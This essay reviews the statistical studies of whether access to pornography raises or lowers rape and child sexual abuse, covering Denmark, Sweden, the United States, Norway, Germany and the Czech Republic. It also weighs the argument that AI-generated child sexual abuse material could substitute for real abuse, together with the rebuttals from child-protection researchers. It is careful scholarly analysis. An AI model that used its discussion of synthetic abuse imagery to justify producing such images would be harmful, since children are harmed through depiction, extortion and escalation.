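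Donnerstein, Linz and Penrod reprinted Court's table in their 1987 book without questioning the Copenhagen figure, though they called his findings "basically uninterpretable". They considered Kutchinsky's findings "on sounder footing" but "necessarily limited to Danish society". This is odd, because the 1985 article they were discussing also covered rape rates in Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Kutchinsky suspected bias. He argued that if national rape rates had not followed the spread of violent pornography, then a decade of laboratory experiments, including Donnerstein's own, had no relevance to real life. His argument goes too far, because an effect seen in the laboratory could also exist outside it but be too small to show in national figures, or be offset by something else.

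### Which years to compare

Both men compared 1964 with 1974, but Denmark's reported rape rate was higher in 1964 than in the year before or after. *Nordic Criminal Statistics 1950–2010* (von Hofer, Lappi-Seppälä and Westfelt, 2012) gives Danish rates of 3.7 in 1963, 5.5 in 1964 and 3.4 in 1965. The rate rose by 4 per cent between 1964 and 1974, but the increase is 54 per cent if measured from 1963 and 68 per cent if measured from 1965.

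The table averages the five years around each date, which removes most of this problem. It covers the four Nordic countries and uses the yearly rates per 100,000 people that von Hofer and his co-authors compiled.

| Country | Rape, 1962–66 | Rape, 1972–76 | Rape, 1982–86 | Rise in rape over the whole period | Rise in assault over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 4.2 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 128% | 190% |
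| Sweden | 7.5 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 58% | 170% |
| Norway | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 141% | 128% |
| Finland | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 4% | 164% |

On these averages, Danish rape reports rose by about 25 per cent in the first decade and more than doubled over two decades, well above Kutchinsky's 50 to 60 per cent. This also weakens his point about restrictive countries, because Denmark's first-decade rise was about the same as those in South Africa and Queensland. Sweden's first-decade rise of 12 per cent was still smaller than theirs.

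Much of the later Danish increase came in 1978, when the police registered 484 rapes, up from 280 in 1977. The assault rate rose by only 8 per cent that year. The rape rate fell a little in 1979 but never returned to its old level. Von Hofer and colleagues list no change in the law or the counting rules for 1978, although the statisticians revised their routines in 1979.

The jump looks more like a change in reporting or recording than a delayed effect of legal pornography, though nothing in the table can confirm that. Someone who believes in escalation could argue that the effect took nine years because it came through boys who grew up with legal pornography, but that should have produced a gradual rise.

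Childress (1992), in *Pornography, "Serious Rape," and Statistics*, objected that Kutchinsky had picked his four countries because pornography was easy to get in them, which left him without a comparison group. Norway and Finland can serve as a rough one for the first decade, since neither had gone as far as Denmark and Sweden by 1974.

Reported rape rose by an average of 19 per cent in the two countries that had legalised all pornography and by 25 per cent in the two that had not, which makes legalisation look slightly protective. The difference-in-differences in rates per 100,000 points the other way:

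(1.08 + 0.90) / 2 − (0.78 + 0.68) / 2 = +0.26.

In a country the size of Denmark, that is about 13 extra reports a year. The estimate changes sign with the unit of measurement, so it is not evidence of an effect in either direction. With so few cases, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

### Other violence as the counterfactual

Kutchinsky's main argument, which used other violence as the counterfactual, depends less on the starting year. Even on five-year averages, rape rose less than assault in both Denmark and Sweden.

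The Williams Committee insisted on much the same comparison in 1979. In the chapter that Backlash reproduces, the committee called it "futile" to examine one class of offence in isolation from crime generally. Reported rape in England and Wales rose by 103 per cent between 1964 and 1974, but violence against the person rose by 172 per cent. Rape had also been increasing long before the date Court gave for the spread of pornography. The committee concluded that on the English and Welsh evidence his case could not "even survive as a plausible hypothesis".

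The committee also would not credit pornography with preventing crime. Early in 1978 police raids cut the supply of sex magazines in London, and reported rapes rose from 75 in the first half of 1977 to 122 in the first half of 1978. Some witnesses saw this as evidence against any claim that pornography stimulates sex crime. The committee refused to conclude anything from so short a period.

Using other violence as the counterfactual for rape is fair only if pornography has no effect on other violence, and if whatever drives that violence, such as drinking or the number of young men, drives rape in the same proportion.

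Sweden's earlier history gives reason to doubt the first condition. Between 1952–56 and 1960–64, well before legalisation, its average rate of reported rape rose by 49 per cent while assault rose by 7 per cent. If the two did not move together before the law changed, there is little reason to assume they would have afterwards. Finland had a huge rise in assault and almost none in rape, so such a gap can appear without full legalisation. Norway had no such gap.

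The result also depends on which violent crimes are compared with rape. Court found that reported rape in London rose by 243 per cent between 1964 and 1977. Woundings and assaults rose slightly more, by 268 per cent, but major violence rose by only 76 per cent. Court had reason to compare rape with other serious offences, but his category of major violence combined murder with infanticide and deaths from dangerous driving, which have little to do with rape.

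A total made up mostly of minor assaults has a different weakness, because it can rise when people report assaults more readily, which makes any increase in rape look small by comparison. This may not have mattered much at first in the Nordic countries. In *Nordic Criminal Statistics 1950-1980*, von Hofer (1982) judged that the rise in assault from the mid-1960s was most likely real, because convictions and alcohol statistics pointed the same way. In a later study, von Hofer and colleagues were more doubtful about recent decades. Results from victim surveys were fairly stable in the 1990s and 2000s, which suggests that changes in reporting may have inflated the police figures for violence considerably.

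A change in the legal definition of rape can also distort the comparison with other violence. By 2004 Sweden's registered rape rate was 3.8 times its 1964 level, and its assault rate was 6.0 times its 1964 level. Sweden changed its law on rape in 2005, and the rape rate rose from 29.3 to 41.9 that year. By 2010 the rape rate was 8.3 times its 1964 level and the assault rate 7.6 times, so Kutchinsky's rule that rape never rose more than other violence no longer held.

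On the second condition, Court cited an experiment in which Donnerstein found that arousing sexual material could, in some circumstances, make men more aggressive towards other men. If pornography raised all violence, comparing rape with assault would hide the harm. But it is hard to believe this explains much of the increase, given how steeply assault also rose in Finland.

### Separating offences from reports

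Small changes in victims' willingness to report rape can greatly change the recorded figures, because so few go to the police. Court quotes a statement from a 1975 seminar in Canberra that only five of 45 women in contact with a rape crisis centre had reported the offence. If the share reporting rose from one in nine to one in six, registered rape would rise by half with no change in offending. The increase Kutchinsky found in Denmark over twenty years was only slightly larger than that.

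Kutchinsky tried to separate changes in reporting from changes in the number of rapes by comparing different kinds of rape. In West Germany, registered rapes by strangers fell from 2,453 in 1971 to 1,511 in 1989, and group rapes from 577 to 246. He argued that victims report these attacks more often than any others, so a drop in reporting could hardly explain why they fell the most. This is good evidence that such attacks became rarer.

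Childress objected to treating stranger rape as the serious kind, and suggested that pornography might encourage rape by dates, husbands and colleagues most. As a rough check, Germany's rates of 11 and 8.0 per 100,000, in a population of a little over 60 million, mean roughly 6,700 reported rapes in 1971 and 5,000 in 1989. Subtracting the attacks by strangers leaves about 4,300 and 3,400, so reported rapes by men the victim knew also fell, by about a fifth. Childress could still answer that pornography made victims less willing to report such men, and the police figures cannot rule that out.

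Sweden had the opposite pattern. The entire increase after 1975 was in completed rapes indoors, while outdoor rapes and attempted indoor rapes stayed level. Kutchinsky took this as a sign of better reporting, because the indoor category includes rape by partners and dates, which victims had often not reported. But a real increase in rape by partners and dates would produce the same pattern. If victims had become more willing to report, the number of attempted rapes recorded indoors should also have risen, and it did not. The Swedish breakdown makes it unlikely that attacks by strangers outdoors became more common, but it doesn't show whether rape indoors did.

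Kutchinsky interpreted these figures somewhat asymmetrically, attributing rises to more reporting and falls to less rape. That is consistent only if victims never became less willing to report rape. He thought growing awareness of the problem made this a safe assumption, but Childress disagreed.

Victim surveys avoid part of the difficulty because interviewers ask a sample of the public about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. In the American survey, the rape rate was 35 per cent lower in 1988 than in 1974. But the rate in police figures rose from 24 to 41 per 100,000 people between 1973 and 1990, according to Reason's *Rape Rap* (1993). *Rape Rap* also cites an estimate by the law professor George Thomas that pornography sales, adjusted for inflation, grew fourfold over two decades.

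The survey and the police figures can both be right only if the share of rapes that police recorded grew more than two and a half times. Changing definitions of acquaintance rape might explain part of that, but such a large change raises the question of how many rapes the survey missed. Kutchinsky replied that missing some cases every year would not distort the trend, and that he could think of nothing in the 1980s that would have made women less willing to tell an interviewer. Childress suggested that pornography itself might have made them less willing, by making coercion seem normal. He offered no evidence for this, and growing public attention to rape should have pushed the survey figures up. The American survey is therefore the best evidence in the four-country comparison that rape did not increase as pornography spread, although it cannot show why the rate fell.

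## Internet access in the United States and Norway

National crime trends reflect everything that changed in a country over the same years, so they cannot isolate the effect of pornography. In the United States, reported rape fell between 1995, when few homes had an internet connection, and 2003, when three in five did. This does not show that online pornography caused the fall, because murder also fell in those years, by about 30 per cent, and hardly anyone would attribute that to pornography.

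The internet reached some places later than others, which gave researchers a comparison they had lacked in Denmark. Economists call this a staggered rollout. It allows a difference-in-differences analysis with many places and several years of data, though the comparison still misleads if the places that went online fastest were also, for example, getting richer fastest.

### American states, 1998 to 2003

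Kendall (2007), in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, used this design on the fifty American states and the District of Columbia. Kendall had no figures on how much pornography people watched, so he used home internet access as a proxy. A national survey asked households in 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2003 whether anyone connected to the internet from home. The share that did rose from 29 to 60 per cent overall, from 24 to 65 per cent in North Dakota, and only from 28 to 47 per cent in New Mexico. For crime, Kendall used the FBI's counts of forcible rapes of women reported to the police.

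The simplest comparison splits the states into the 26 where access grew fastest and the 25 where it grew slowest.

| Reported offences per 100,000 people | 1990 | 1995 | 2003 | Change, 1995–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape, fast-growing states | 35.6 | 33.6 | 28.9 | −14% |
| Rape, slow-growing states | 44.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 | −6% |
| Murder, fast-growing states | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 | −29% |
| Murder, slow-growing states | 10.6 | 10.0 | 6.9 | −31% |

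Rape fell by 4.7 per 100,000 in the fast states and by 2.5 in the slow ones, a difference-in-differences of −2.2. Murder fell by nearly the same percentage in both groups. Kendall adds that the gap in rape rates between the groups hardly changed from 1990 to 1995, so the later difference does not appear to continue an earlier trend.

Data from a longer period are less reassuring. The rate was lower in the fast states than in the slow states by 11.6 in 1980, 10.0 in 1985, 8.4 in 1990, 8.7 in 1995 and 10.9 in 2003. The gap narrowed by 3.2 during the 1980s, before the web existed, so its widening by 2.2 between 1995 and 2003 could easily have been unrelated to the internet.

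The main estimate comes from a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant:

log(rape rate) = b × internet access + other factors + state effect + year effect.

The state and year effects account for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. The other factors included the numbers of police and prisoners, unemployment, income, beer consumption, the age structure of the population and the share of homes with a computer. The estimate of b was −0.73, which means that reported rape was about 7.3 per cent lower for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of households online. At the 2003 level, that is about 6,800 fewer reported rapes a year.

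Kendall tested how far this result depended on the choice of controls by running the regression with every possible combination of thirteen of them, 8,192 in total. The estimate was always negative, but it averaged −0.31, less than half the size of the main estimate, and was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level in only 31 per cent of the regressions. Because all the regressions use the same 204 observations, their agreement on the sign is weaker evidence than it sounds.

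One of the thirteen controls deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. In the main regression, the coefficient on computer ownership is +0.64, nearly as large as the one on internet access and in the opposite direction. In those years a household usually needed a computer to go online. For households that bought a computer and connected it, the two effects almost cancel:

−0.730 + 0.641 = −0.089,

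which is less than 1 per cent fewer rapes for every ten households in a hundred. The estimate of 7.3 per cent therefore applies only when computer ownership stays the same and more of the existing computers go online. That might be the right comparison, since it separates the internet from technology in general. But it is hard to see why computers without an internet connection would increase rape by 6 per cent. A likelier explanation is that the two series rose so closely together that the regression could not separate them reliably.

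### Other crimes and the age of offenders

Kendall acknowledged that the main estimate would not convince anyone by itself, and added two checks.

The first, like Kutchinsky's, compared rape with other crimes. If something like better policing had caused the fall in rape, those crimes should also have fallen in the fast states. The estimates for violent crime as a whole and for property crime showed slight rises that could easily have been chance, and the margins of error were narrow enough to rule out a fall as large as the one for rape, which supports the result. Arrest figures for 18 lesser offences add little, because the margins of error were so wide that an effect as large as the one on rape could have gone unnoticed in any of them. The only clear changes were fewer arrests for prostitution and more police contacts with runaway children.

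However, rape may have causes of its own, so Kendall measured how closely it had followed other crimes in the 1980s. The correlations across states were between 0.64 and 0.73, but fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 with the regression's controls. Something could therefore have reduced rape without much effect on murder or theft.

The second check compared age groups. A teenager living with his parents had trouble buying pornographic magazines or tapes and even more trouble hiding them, so the internet should have widened his access more than that of a man with his own flat. If online pornography was a substitute for rape, rape should have fallen most among the young. With each rise of ten percentage points in the share of households online, rape arrests fell by 29 per cent among men aged 15 to 19 and by 17 per cent among those aged 20 to 24, but only the first figure was statistically significant.

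The pattern is what substitution would produce, but it is less clear than Kendall suggests. The margins of error for the two youngest groups overlap widely, so the figures do not establish that teenagers differed from men in their early twenties. Kendall writes that the estimates for older men were all positive, but the table has negative ones for ages 35 to 39 and 45 to 49. The estimate for men aged 45 to 49 is a fall of 27 per cent, almost as large as the one for teenagers, though with so few arrests it may mean nothing. The teenage estimate is also too large to take literally. It implies that a national rise of 31 points in internet access would have prevented about 21 arrests per 100,000 young men, when the average rate over the period was only 24.

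The age pattern helps distinguish the effect of pornography from the effects of other things an internet connection brings, such as dating sites, chat rooms, games and more evenings at home. Kendall argued that dating sites would have affected older men too, since about half the users of one large site gave their age as 25 or over and none as under 18. More evenings at home should have reduced assaults as well as rapes, but violent crime did not fall. Games and chat rooms are harder to rule out because teenagers also used them heavily.

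### Post-office boxes as an instrument

Households choose whether to go online, and those that do may differ from those that don't in ways that surveys don't record. Economists often deal with this by finding an instrument, a factor that affects internet access but should not affect crime in any other way. They then estimate the effect of access using only the differences in access that the instrument explains.

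In *Pornography and Social Ills*, Wongsurawat (2006) estimated the effect of *Penthouse* on reported rape using post-office boxes, which were much more common per household in some American cities than in others. A man who didn't want his family or neighbours to know he bought the magazine could have it sent to a box. An ordinary regression for the early 1990s suggested that each additional percentage point of households buying the magazine went with six or seven more reported rapes per 100,000 people. When boxes were used as an instrument for purchases, the estimate was 40 to 50 fewer reported rapes per 100,000.

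The reversal suggests that cities where *Penthouse* sold well had more rape for other reasons. But the new estimate cannot be right as it stands. In the average city, 1.3 per cent of households bought the magazine, and there were 45 reported rapes per 100,000 people. The estimate implies that raising that share to 2.3 per cent would have nearly eliminated reported rape, yet the share in Jacksonville, North Carolina, was 3.7 per cent.

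Such numbers can arise when an instrument shifts access only slightly. In the ten cities with the most boxes per household, 1.69 per cent of households bought the magazine, compared with 1.28 per cent in the ten with the fewest, a gap of 0.41 points. Suppose the cities with more boxes had 10 fewer rapes per 100,000 for some unrelated reason. The method would credit the magazine with the difference and scale it up to

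−10 / 0.41 = −24

for each percentage point of sales. Wongsurawat warns that the instrument may be too weak to rely on.

### Norway's broadband programme

*Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) had a stronger design. Between 2000 and 2008, a public programme with limited funding extended broadband across Norway, reaching some municipalities years before others. According to What Works Growth's *How to evaluate case study*, Telenor, a state-owned company, built most of the network, and the government also gave about $50 million to projects that rural municipalities proposed. The network's arrival in a municipality affected how many households there went online, but should not otherwise have affected how many people there committed rape.

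In Norway, reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes all rose substantially as internet use spread, the opposite of the American result. According to estimates from a 2011 draft, quoted by the political-science site Good Authority, each additional percentage point of internet use was associated with 0.14 more reported rapes and 0.16 more reported cases of child sexual abuse per 100,000 people, though only the rape estimate was statistically significant. Norway had about 15 reported rapes per 100,000 people, so a ten-point increase in internet use would raise that rate by about 9 per cent.

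The number of rapes this estimate implies depends on whether the comparison removes all the growth in internet use or only the part due to broadband. The writer at Good Authority multiplied the estimate by the 50-point growth in internet use and was surprised to find that the internet would account for about half of all reported rapes. The draft gives a much lower share, saying that about one in eleven rapes in 2006 would not have happened without broadband. That passage is quoted in *Does internet use trigger sex crime?* (2011), a MetaFilter discussion started by the user wilful. The two figures are compatible if most Norwegians would otherwise have gone online over telephone lines, so that broadband added only about seven points to internet use.

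The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the rollout was arbitrary. The draft describes the criteria for choosing which municipalities received money as "somewhat unclear". Councils that made the effort to apply for broadband money may also have governed growing towns, which attract young men.

### Reports, meetings and behaviour

Bhuller and colleagues describe three ways the internet could raise registered sex crime. Victims might become more willing to report, offenders and victims might meet more easily, or people might become more inclined to offend, which is the only one of the three that would be escalation.

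To test for a change in reporting, the researchers checked how many reported cases led to charges. If the internet had encouraged people to report offences they would once have kept to themselves, the additional cases should have been weaker on average, and a smaller share should have led to charges. The share did not fall, and the time between the offence and the report did not change. This is better evidence than anything available for Denmark, but a participant in the MetaFilter discussion pointed out that many unreported rapes are by men the victim knows. Police don't have to search for such a suspect, so these cases could be easier to charge than the average report.

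There is less evidence on whether the internet helped men meet victims. The draft found no effect of internet use on other types of crime, which is evidence against the idea that it simply changed how people spent their time. But this result does not rule out an effect through meetings, because a chat room that helped men find victims would raise sex crime without affecting burglary.

The most direct evidence about pornography comes from the Swedish border. Norway enforced a ban on distributing pornography, while Swedish shops sold it legally. Norwegians near the border could already get it, so the internet changed their access less. If pornography was responsible for the effect, the effect should have been smaller near the border, and the draft reports that it was. However, places near the border differ from the rest of Norway in other ways, and the draft acknowledges that the comparison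 cannot rule out changes in reporting or meetings.

Norway enforced the ban, but some illegal films still reached cable viewers. Gabrielsen (1995), in *Action against Pornographic Broadcasts*, describes the Norwegian media authority acting against a Swedish film channel that had been showing illegal films on cable several times a week. IRIS's *Norwegian Ban on Certain Cross-Border Television Broadcasts Compatible with EEA Law* reports that Norway was still defending its restrictions on such broadcasts in 2003, partway through the broadband rollout.

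### Why the two studies disagree

The Norwegian draft attributes the contrast with Kendall's result to differences in earlier access to pornography. Americans had been able to buy or rent pornographic videos for years, so the internet added less for them than for Norwegians. This explains why the effect should be larger in Norway, but not why it should have the opposite sign, since a smaller increase in access to something that raises rape should still raise it, only by less.

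If both results are right, the people who gained access must have differed. In the United States they were mainly teenagers, if Kendall's account is correct, while in Norway they included adults who had never had easy access to pornographic films. The material differed too. Many American homes in 1998 connected by telephone, which suited photographs better than films, whereas the Norwegian study is about broadband. Timing could also matter, since Kendall's design detects only effects that appear within the same year, and escalation might take longer.

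One of the studies may also be wrong, and the American one is the weaker of the two. It relies on households' own decisions to go online, because the instruments Kendall tried, including state sales taxes, were too weak. It covers 51 places, while the Norwegian researchers had data on municipalities across a whole country and records of individual cases. Its main estimate also depends heavily on controlling for computers.

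*The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) complicates the comparison with evidence from a third country, Germany. It uses the fact that homes in western Germany more than 4,200 metres from the nearest distribution frame, a junction in a telephone network laid out in the 1960s, could not get broadband over the telephone line without expensive work. Where broadband was available, reported child sexual abuse fell and rape did not change. But the estimated fall is implausibly large, at 0.059 cases per 10,000 people for each percentage point of availability, when the total was only about 1.05 cases per 10,000. At that rate, a rise of 18 points would have eliminated all cases, and availability rose from zero to 84 per cent.

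Pornography had been legal in Germany and the United States since the 1970s, but not in Norway. The three studies are therefore consistent with the idea that a sudden supply of pornography increases rape where people had little before, but not where they already had plenty. Denmark doesn't fit this idea well, because it also went from a ban to open sale, without a clear effect on reported rape. But Danes in 1969 got magazines and shops, which are very different from unlimited video at home. With one study for each country and such doubtful estimates, the Norwegian result is a good reason not to assume that the effect is always substitution, but it is weaker evidence that pornography was the cause.

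### Age checks as the reverse change

Since 2023, several American states, beginning with Louisiana, have required pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. Britain has enforced a similar rule since July 2025. These laws make pornography harder to get, especially for teenagers, which is the opposite of the change the earlier studies examined.

The American laws suit a staggered comparison because they took effect at different times in different states. Britain's rule applied to the whole country at once, so researchers there, as in Denmark, have no unaffected region for comparison. The American laws also allow a direct test of Kendall's theory that private access to pornography reduced rape among boys living with their parents. If the theory is right, rape arrests of 15- to 17-year-olds should rise in states with age checks compared with states without them, while arrests of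 men in their thirties should change much less. If the Norwegian researchers are right about pornography, arrests of teenagers should fall.

Any such study first has to measure how much less pornography people watch. The drop in recorded visits to sites that comply with the law will exaggerate the drop in viewing, because a teenager can switch to a site that ignores the law or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. Either way, he keeps watching but is no longer counted in his state's figures. A rise in web searches for VPNs would suggest that people are looking for a way around the checks, but would not show how many find one.

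Offences are even harder to measure because the numbers are small. In Kendall's data, police made about 24 rape arrests a year for every 100,000 males aged 15 to 19, so a state with 150,000 males of that age would have about 36. A 7 per cent change would be two or three arrests, but chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about six. Twenty such states would have 720 arrests in total, and the same percentage change would be about 50 arrests, compared with chance variation of about 27. With that many states, an effect as large as Kendall's estimate might be just detectable after a year, provided that the laws reduced how much pornography teenagers watch.

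## Child abuse figures and the argument that synthetic images could substitute

The studies of internet access were mostly about how adult pornography affects rates of rape. Milton Diamond, a sex researcher at the University of Hawaii, applied Kutchinsky's method to the sexual abuse of children. He concluded that abuse is lower where CSAM is easy to get, and suggested that artificial images might have the same effect without involving real children. Image generators can now make such images cheaply, so lawmakers have to decide whether he was right.

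### The Czech Republic before and after 1989

Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography, including *Playboy*. When the regime fell in November and December 1989, the authorities largely stopped enforcing the ban and pornography went on open sale. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2010) compares crimes reported in the Czech part of the country during about 15 years of prohibition with those reported in the next 18 years. Possession of CSAM did not become an offence until October 2007, so the study comes up in arguments about synthetic images.

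| Reported offence | First year of data | After 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 1974 | Fell at once, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, then fell again |
| Rape | 1971 | Rose briefly, then returned to about 500–750 a year |
| Indecent exposure, peeping and similar | 1986 | Fell |
| Battery and robbery | 1971 | Rose |
| Non-sexual murder | 1986 | Rose sharply |

The results for rape are fairly reassuring. Reports did not settle at a higher level, even though the number of men aged 15 to 64 grew by 15.5 per cent between 1971 and 2007 and a legal change in 2000 broadened the definition of rape. Reports of battery and robbery rose over the same period, so Czech police were evidently still recording crime. The results for minor sexual offences and murder are weaker because the data include only four years from before pornography became widely available.

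Diamond and his co-authors make the bolder claim that availability helped to reduce child abuse. They used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the year-to-year scatter around them. Values above about 2 usually count as statistically significant, and theirs was 6.7. But the result does not depend on the order of the years within each period, so the test cannot distinguish a sudden drop in 1989 from a slow decline that was already under way.

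Suppose that reports had fallen by the same number every year from 1974 to 2007, and that nothing special happened in 1989. The average for the last 18 years would be lower than the average for the first 16 by 17 years' worth of decline. The standard error of that difference, which reflects the scatter, would be 1.744 years' worth. So

t = 17 / 1.744 = 9.7.

A steady decline unrelated to pornography would therefore give a more impressive result than the one the authors found. Random variation would lower that figure, quite possibly to about 6.7. They acknowledge that the actual decline began in the early 1970s, for reasons they do not know.

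The study's online text also appears to contain a copying error. It gives t = 6.7 with 32 degrees of freedom for both child abuse and rape. In this test the degrees of freedom are the number of yearly figures minus two, which fits child abuse, with 34 figures, but not rape, with 37. A value of 6.7 would also mean that rape had changed a great deal, but the authors report that it stayed about the same. The journal published an erratum in October 2011, and anyone quoting the statistics should check the corrected version.

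Even a clear break in 1989 would be hard to attribute to pornography, because the political system collapsed in the same weeks. The authors suggest that rape rose briefly because offenders expected the chaos to hide them. They attribute the rise in child abuse reports in the late 1990s to a government campaign against child prostitution, and think that false accusations in a growing number of divorce disputes may explain part of the earlier increase.

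These explanations may be right, but if chaos could hide rapes, it could also have hidden child abuse in 1990. The paper treats the rises as products of special circumstances and the falls as changes in behaviour, much as Kutchinsky did with rape. In the paper's defence, a police force in disarray should have recorded fewer robberies too, and it recorded more. However, robbery victims can usually report the crime themselves, while an abused child often depends on an adult to notice and go to the police.

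The paper also cites surveys from 1993, 1998 and 2003 in which about half of Czechs consistently had reservations about pornography. If attitudes were stable, growing permissiveness cannot easily explain the fall in reports, though it might in Denmark. But the first survey came four years after the revolution, so the surveys could not measure any change in attitudes during the years when reports dropped.

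### How much material circulated

The Czech study had no figures on how much CSAM people possessed. The criminal code still restricted the production and sale of pornography, and enforcement focused particularly on material involving children. Possessing CSAM was legal, but we cannot infer from this how many people had it or whether the number grew after 1989.

The circulation figures come mostly from a publisher of pornographic magazines. Its sales rose rapidly from 1990 and passed 4 million copies in 1995, which was also one of the peak years for child abuse reports. If magazines were replacing abuse, reports should have been low that year. The campaign against child prostitution might explain the discrepancy, but if so, the reports did not measure the same thing throughout the series.

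Diamond and colleagues write that their results are similar to findings from Denmark and Japan. But Kutchinsky's Copenhagen series covers only the first 18 months of legal sale, so it provides little evidence about the effect of CSAM.

Diamond and Uchiyama reported in 1999 that sex crimes in Japan fell as pornography spread. According to the University of Hawaii's account, local authorities listed about 20,000 items as harmful to minors in 1970 and 76,000 in 1996. Japan had no specific law against CSAM at the time. But the lists also included violent material, and their length depended partly on how zealous officials were. Judges relaxed their interpretation of the obscenity law gradually, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison.

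Kingston and Malamuth (2011) commented on the Czech study in *Problems with aggregate data and the importance of individual differences*. They criticised its reliance on national totals and pointed to research on how pornography affects certain individuals. Such totals, whether Czech or Danish, can conceal opposite effects in different people.

### The case for artificial images

Diamond and his co-authors wrote that they did not approve of using real children to make pornography, but that "artificially produced materials might serve". They believed that potential offenders would masturbate to such material and so be less likely to abuse a child.

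They also cited research by Weiss suggesting that many people who abuse children have no particular sexual preference for them and use a child as a substitute for an adult partner. If so, adult pornography should suit these abusers at least as well as images of children would, which undercuts the proposal. The case for synthetic CSAM has to rest on the abusers who do prefer children.

In *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, the philosophers Moen and Sterri (2018) argue that sexual contact with children is wrong because it exposes them to a high risk of serious harm. They point out that this reason does not apply directly to images made without a real child, so anyone who thinks using such images is wrong needs another argument.

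One objection to synthetic images is that using them is disrespectful and displays a bad character. Moen and Sterri reply that people do not choose to be attracted to children, and that someone who uses a substitute in order to leave children alone is showing concern for them. Another objection, which they call the triggering argument, is a version of the escalation argument: using the images could lead users to abuse children. Whether it does is an empirical question that philosophy cannot settle.

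The substitution argument is strongest for a man who would otherwise abuse a child, and for images that involve no real child at any stage. Lawmakers who allow synthetic CSAM, and companies that release models able to make it, also have to consider everyone else who would use the images or the models, and what they would use them for.

### The reply from child-protection researchers

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that technology has made the substitution argument outdated. They describe seven kinds of harm, several of which would occur even if the images never led any user to abuse a child. Portnoff works for Thorn, a child-safety organisation, but contributed in a personal capacity.

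Critics' most direct objection to the substitution argument is that synthetic images often depict real children. Offenders have used AI tools to make new images of people whose abuse was photographed years ago, and to turn innocent pictures from social media into sexual ones. Some widely used models were also trained on datasets that contained links to CSAM. Denmark banned the sale of CSAM in 1980 because of this same harm to the child in the picture.

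Synthetic images also make coercion easier. An offender who once needed a real nude picture to blackmail a teenager can now fabricate one and threaten to publish it. Among reports of financial sexual extortion with identifiable tactics, 11 per cent involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. Adolescents have used similar tools on classmates, which hardly came up as a possibility in the earlier debate about adults with a sexual interest in children.

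Investigators also lose time to synthetic images, because when police find a realistic image, they need to know whether it shows a child who is in danger now. Companies that report AI-generated images do not always label them as such, sometimes because they are afraid of wrongly dismissing a picture of a real victim. An offender can also alter a photograph of real abuse and remove details that would have helped police find the child.

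The researchers' argument about escalation is less certain. They suggest that users may get used to synthetic material and look for something more extreme, or that people who had avoided CSAM may try it because it seems harmless. Some users have discussed sharing AI images as a "gateway" to photographs of real abuse. But Ó Ciardha and his co-authors acknowledge that little evidence directly links beliefs that minimise harm to a greater risk of offending.

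The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime* adds observations from websites where people shared AI images of children. Commenters there frequently offered to trade photographs of real abuse, and seemed to regard AI images as a supplement to them rather than a replacement. This is good evidence that such sites can lead users to real CSAM. It is weaker evidence of how many people use synthetic images as a substitute, because someone who does so privately has little reason to join the discussion.

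Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that Diamond's results are hard to interpret because they come from natural experiments, not controlled ones. But the survey they cite as evidence of escalation was not a controlled experiment either, and the objection is too general, since nobody could ethically run a controlled trial in which children might be abused. The more specific problems with the Czech study are the earlier trend, the collapse of the regime and the missing data on CSAM.

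There is still room for research on whether some tightly controlled synthetic material might help particular people avoid offending, provided it does not depict real children or draw on images of them. A clinic can give a patient a measured dose of a restricted drug and monitor the effects. Similar control is conceivable with a hosted model but not with open weights, so even a successful clinical trial would not show that general release was safe.

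### Evidence about individual users

Following people who use CSAM seems a more direct way to test the two theories. In *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending*, Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues (2009) examined the records of 231 Swiss men whom police had identified in 2002 as suspected customers of an American website. Two already had convictions for sexually abusing children. Over the next six years, courts convicted none of the 231 of a new contact offence, meaning one involving physical abuse of a victim. Counting investigations and charges as well adds two men, under 1 per cent, one of whom already had a conviction for a contact offence.

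Two cases among 231 men are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 per cent. The study's abstract also understates the total for all new sexual and violent offences on the broader definition. It gives 3 per cent, while the main text and table give 6 per cent, or 14 men, most of whom had been caught with illegal pornography again.

The researchers concluded that using CSAM alone was not a risk factor for contact offences, at least for men who had not committed one before. Their data cannot show this, because they had no comparison group of men who did not use it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over six years police investigated one in every 2,000 comparable Swiss men for child sexual abuse. The expected number among 231 men would be

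231 / 2,000 = 0.12,

and two cases would be about 17 times as many. A risk can be low in absolute terms and still be far above normal. Even a genuine excess would not prove escalation, because men with a sexual interest in children might be more likely both to look at CSAM and to commit abuse.

The sample was unusual too. Customers needed a credit card and enough English to use the site, and 45 per cent of those with known occupations worked in jobs requiring a university-level qualification. All the men in the sample also knew that the police had found them, which may have deterred some from offending. In an earlier study by Seto and Eke, 24 per cent of CSAM offenders already had a record of contact offences against children, compared with 1 per cent of the Swiss sample.

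Criminal records also miss most abuse. *Legal revision of "child pornography" (§184b German Criminal Code)* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled 21 studies, with 4,464 online sex offenders in total. About one in eight had a known contact offence. In the studies that asked the offenders themselves, 55 per cent admitted one. The two groups were not identical, so comparing these figures does not show exactly how much abuse goes unrecorded, but the amount is clearly large.

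In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (2022), Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues tried to reach people the police had not caught. They worked with search engines on the dark web, which requires special software and hides users' identities. Anyone who searched for a term associated only with CSAM saw a link to an anonymous survey. Of the 1,546 users they analysed, 42 per cent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 58 per cent feared that viewing it might lead them to sexual acts with a child or adult.

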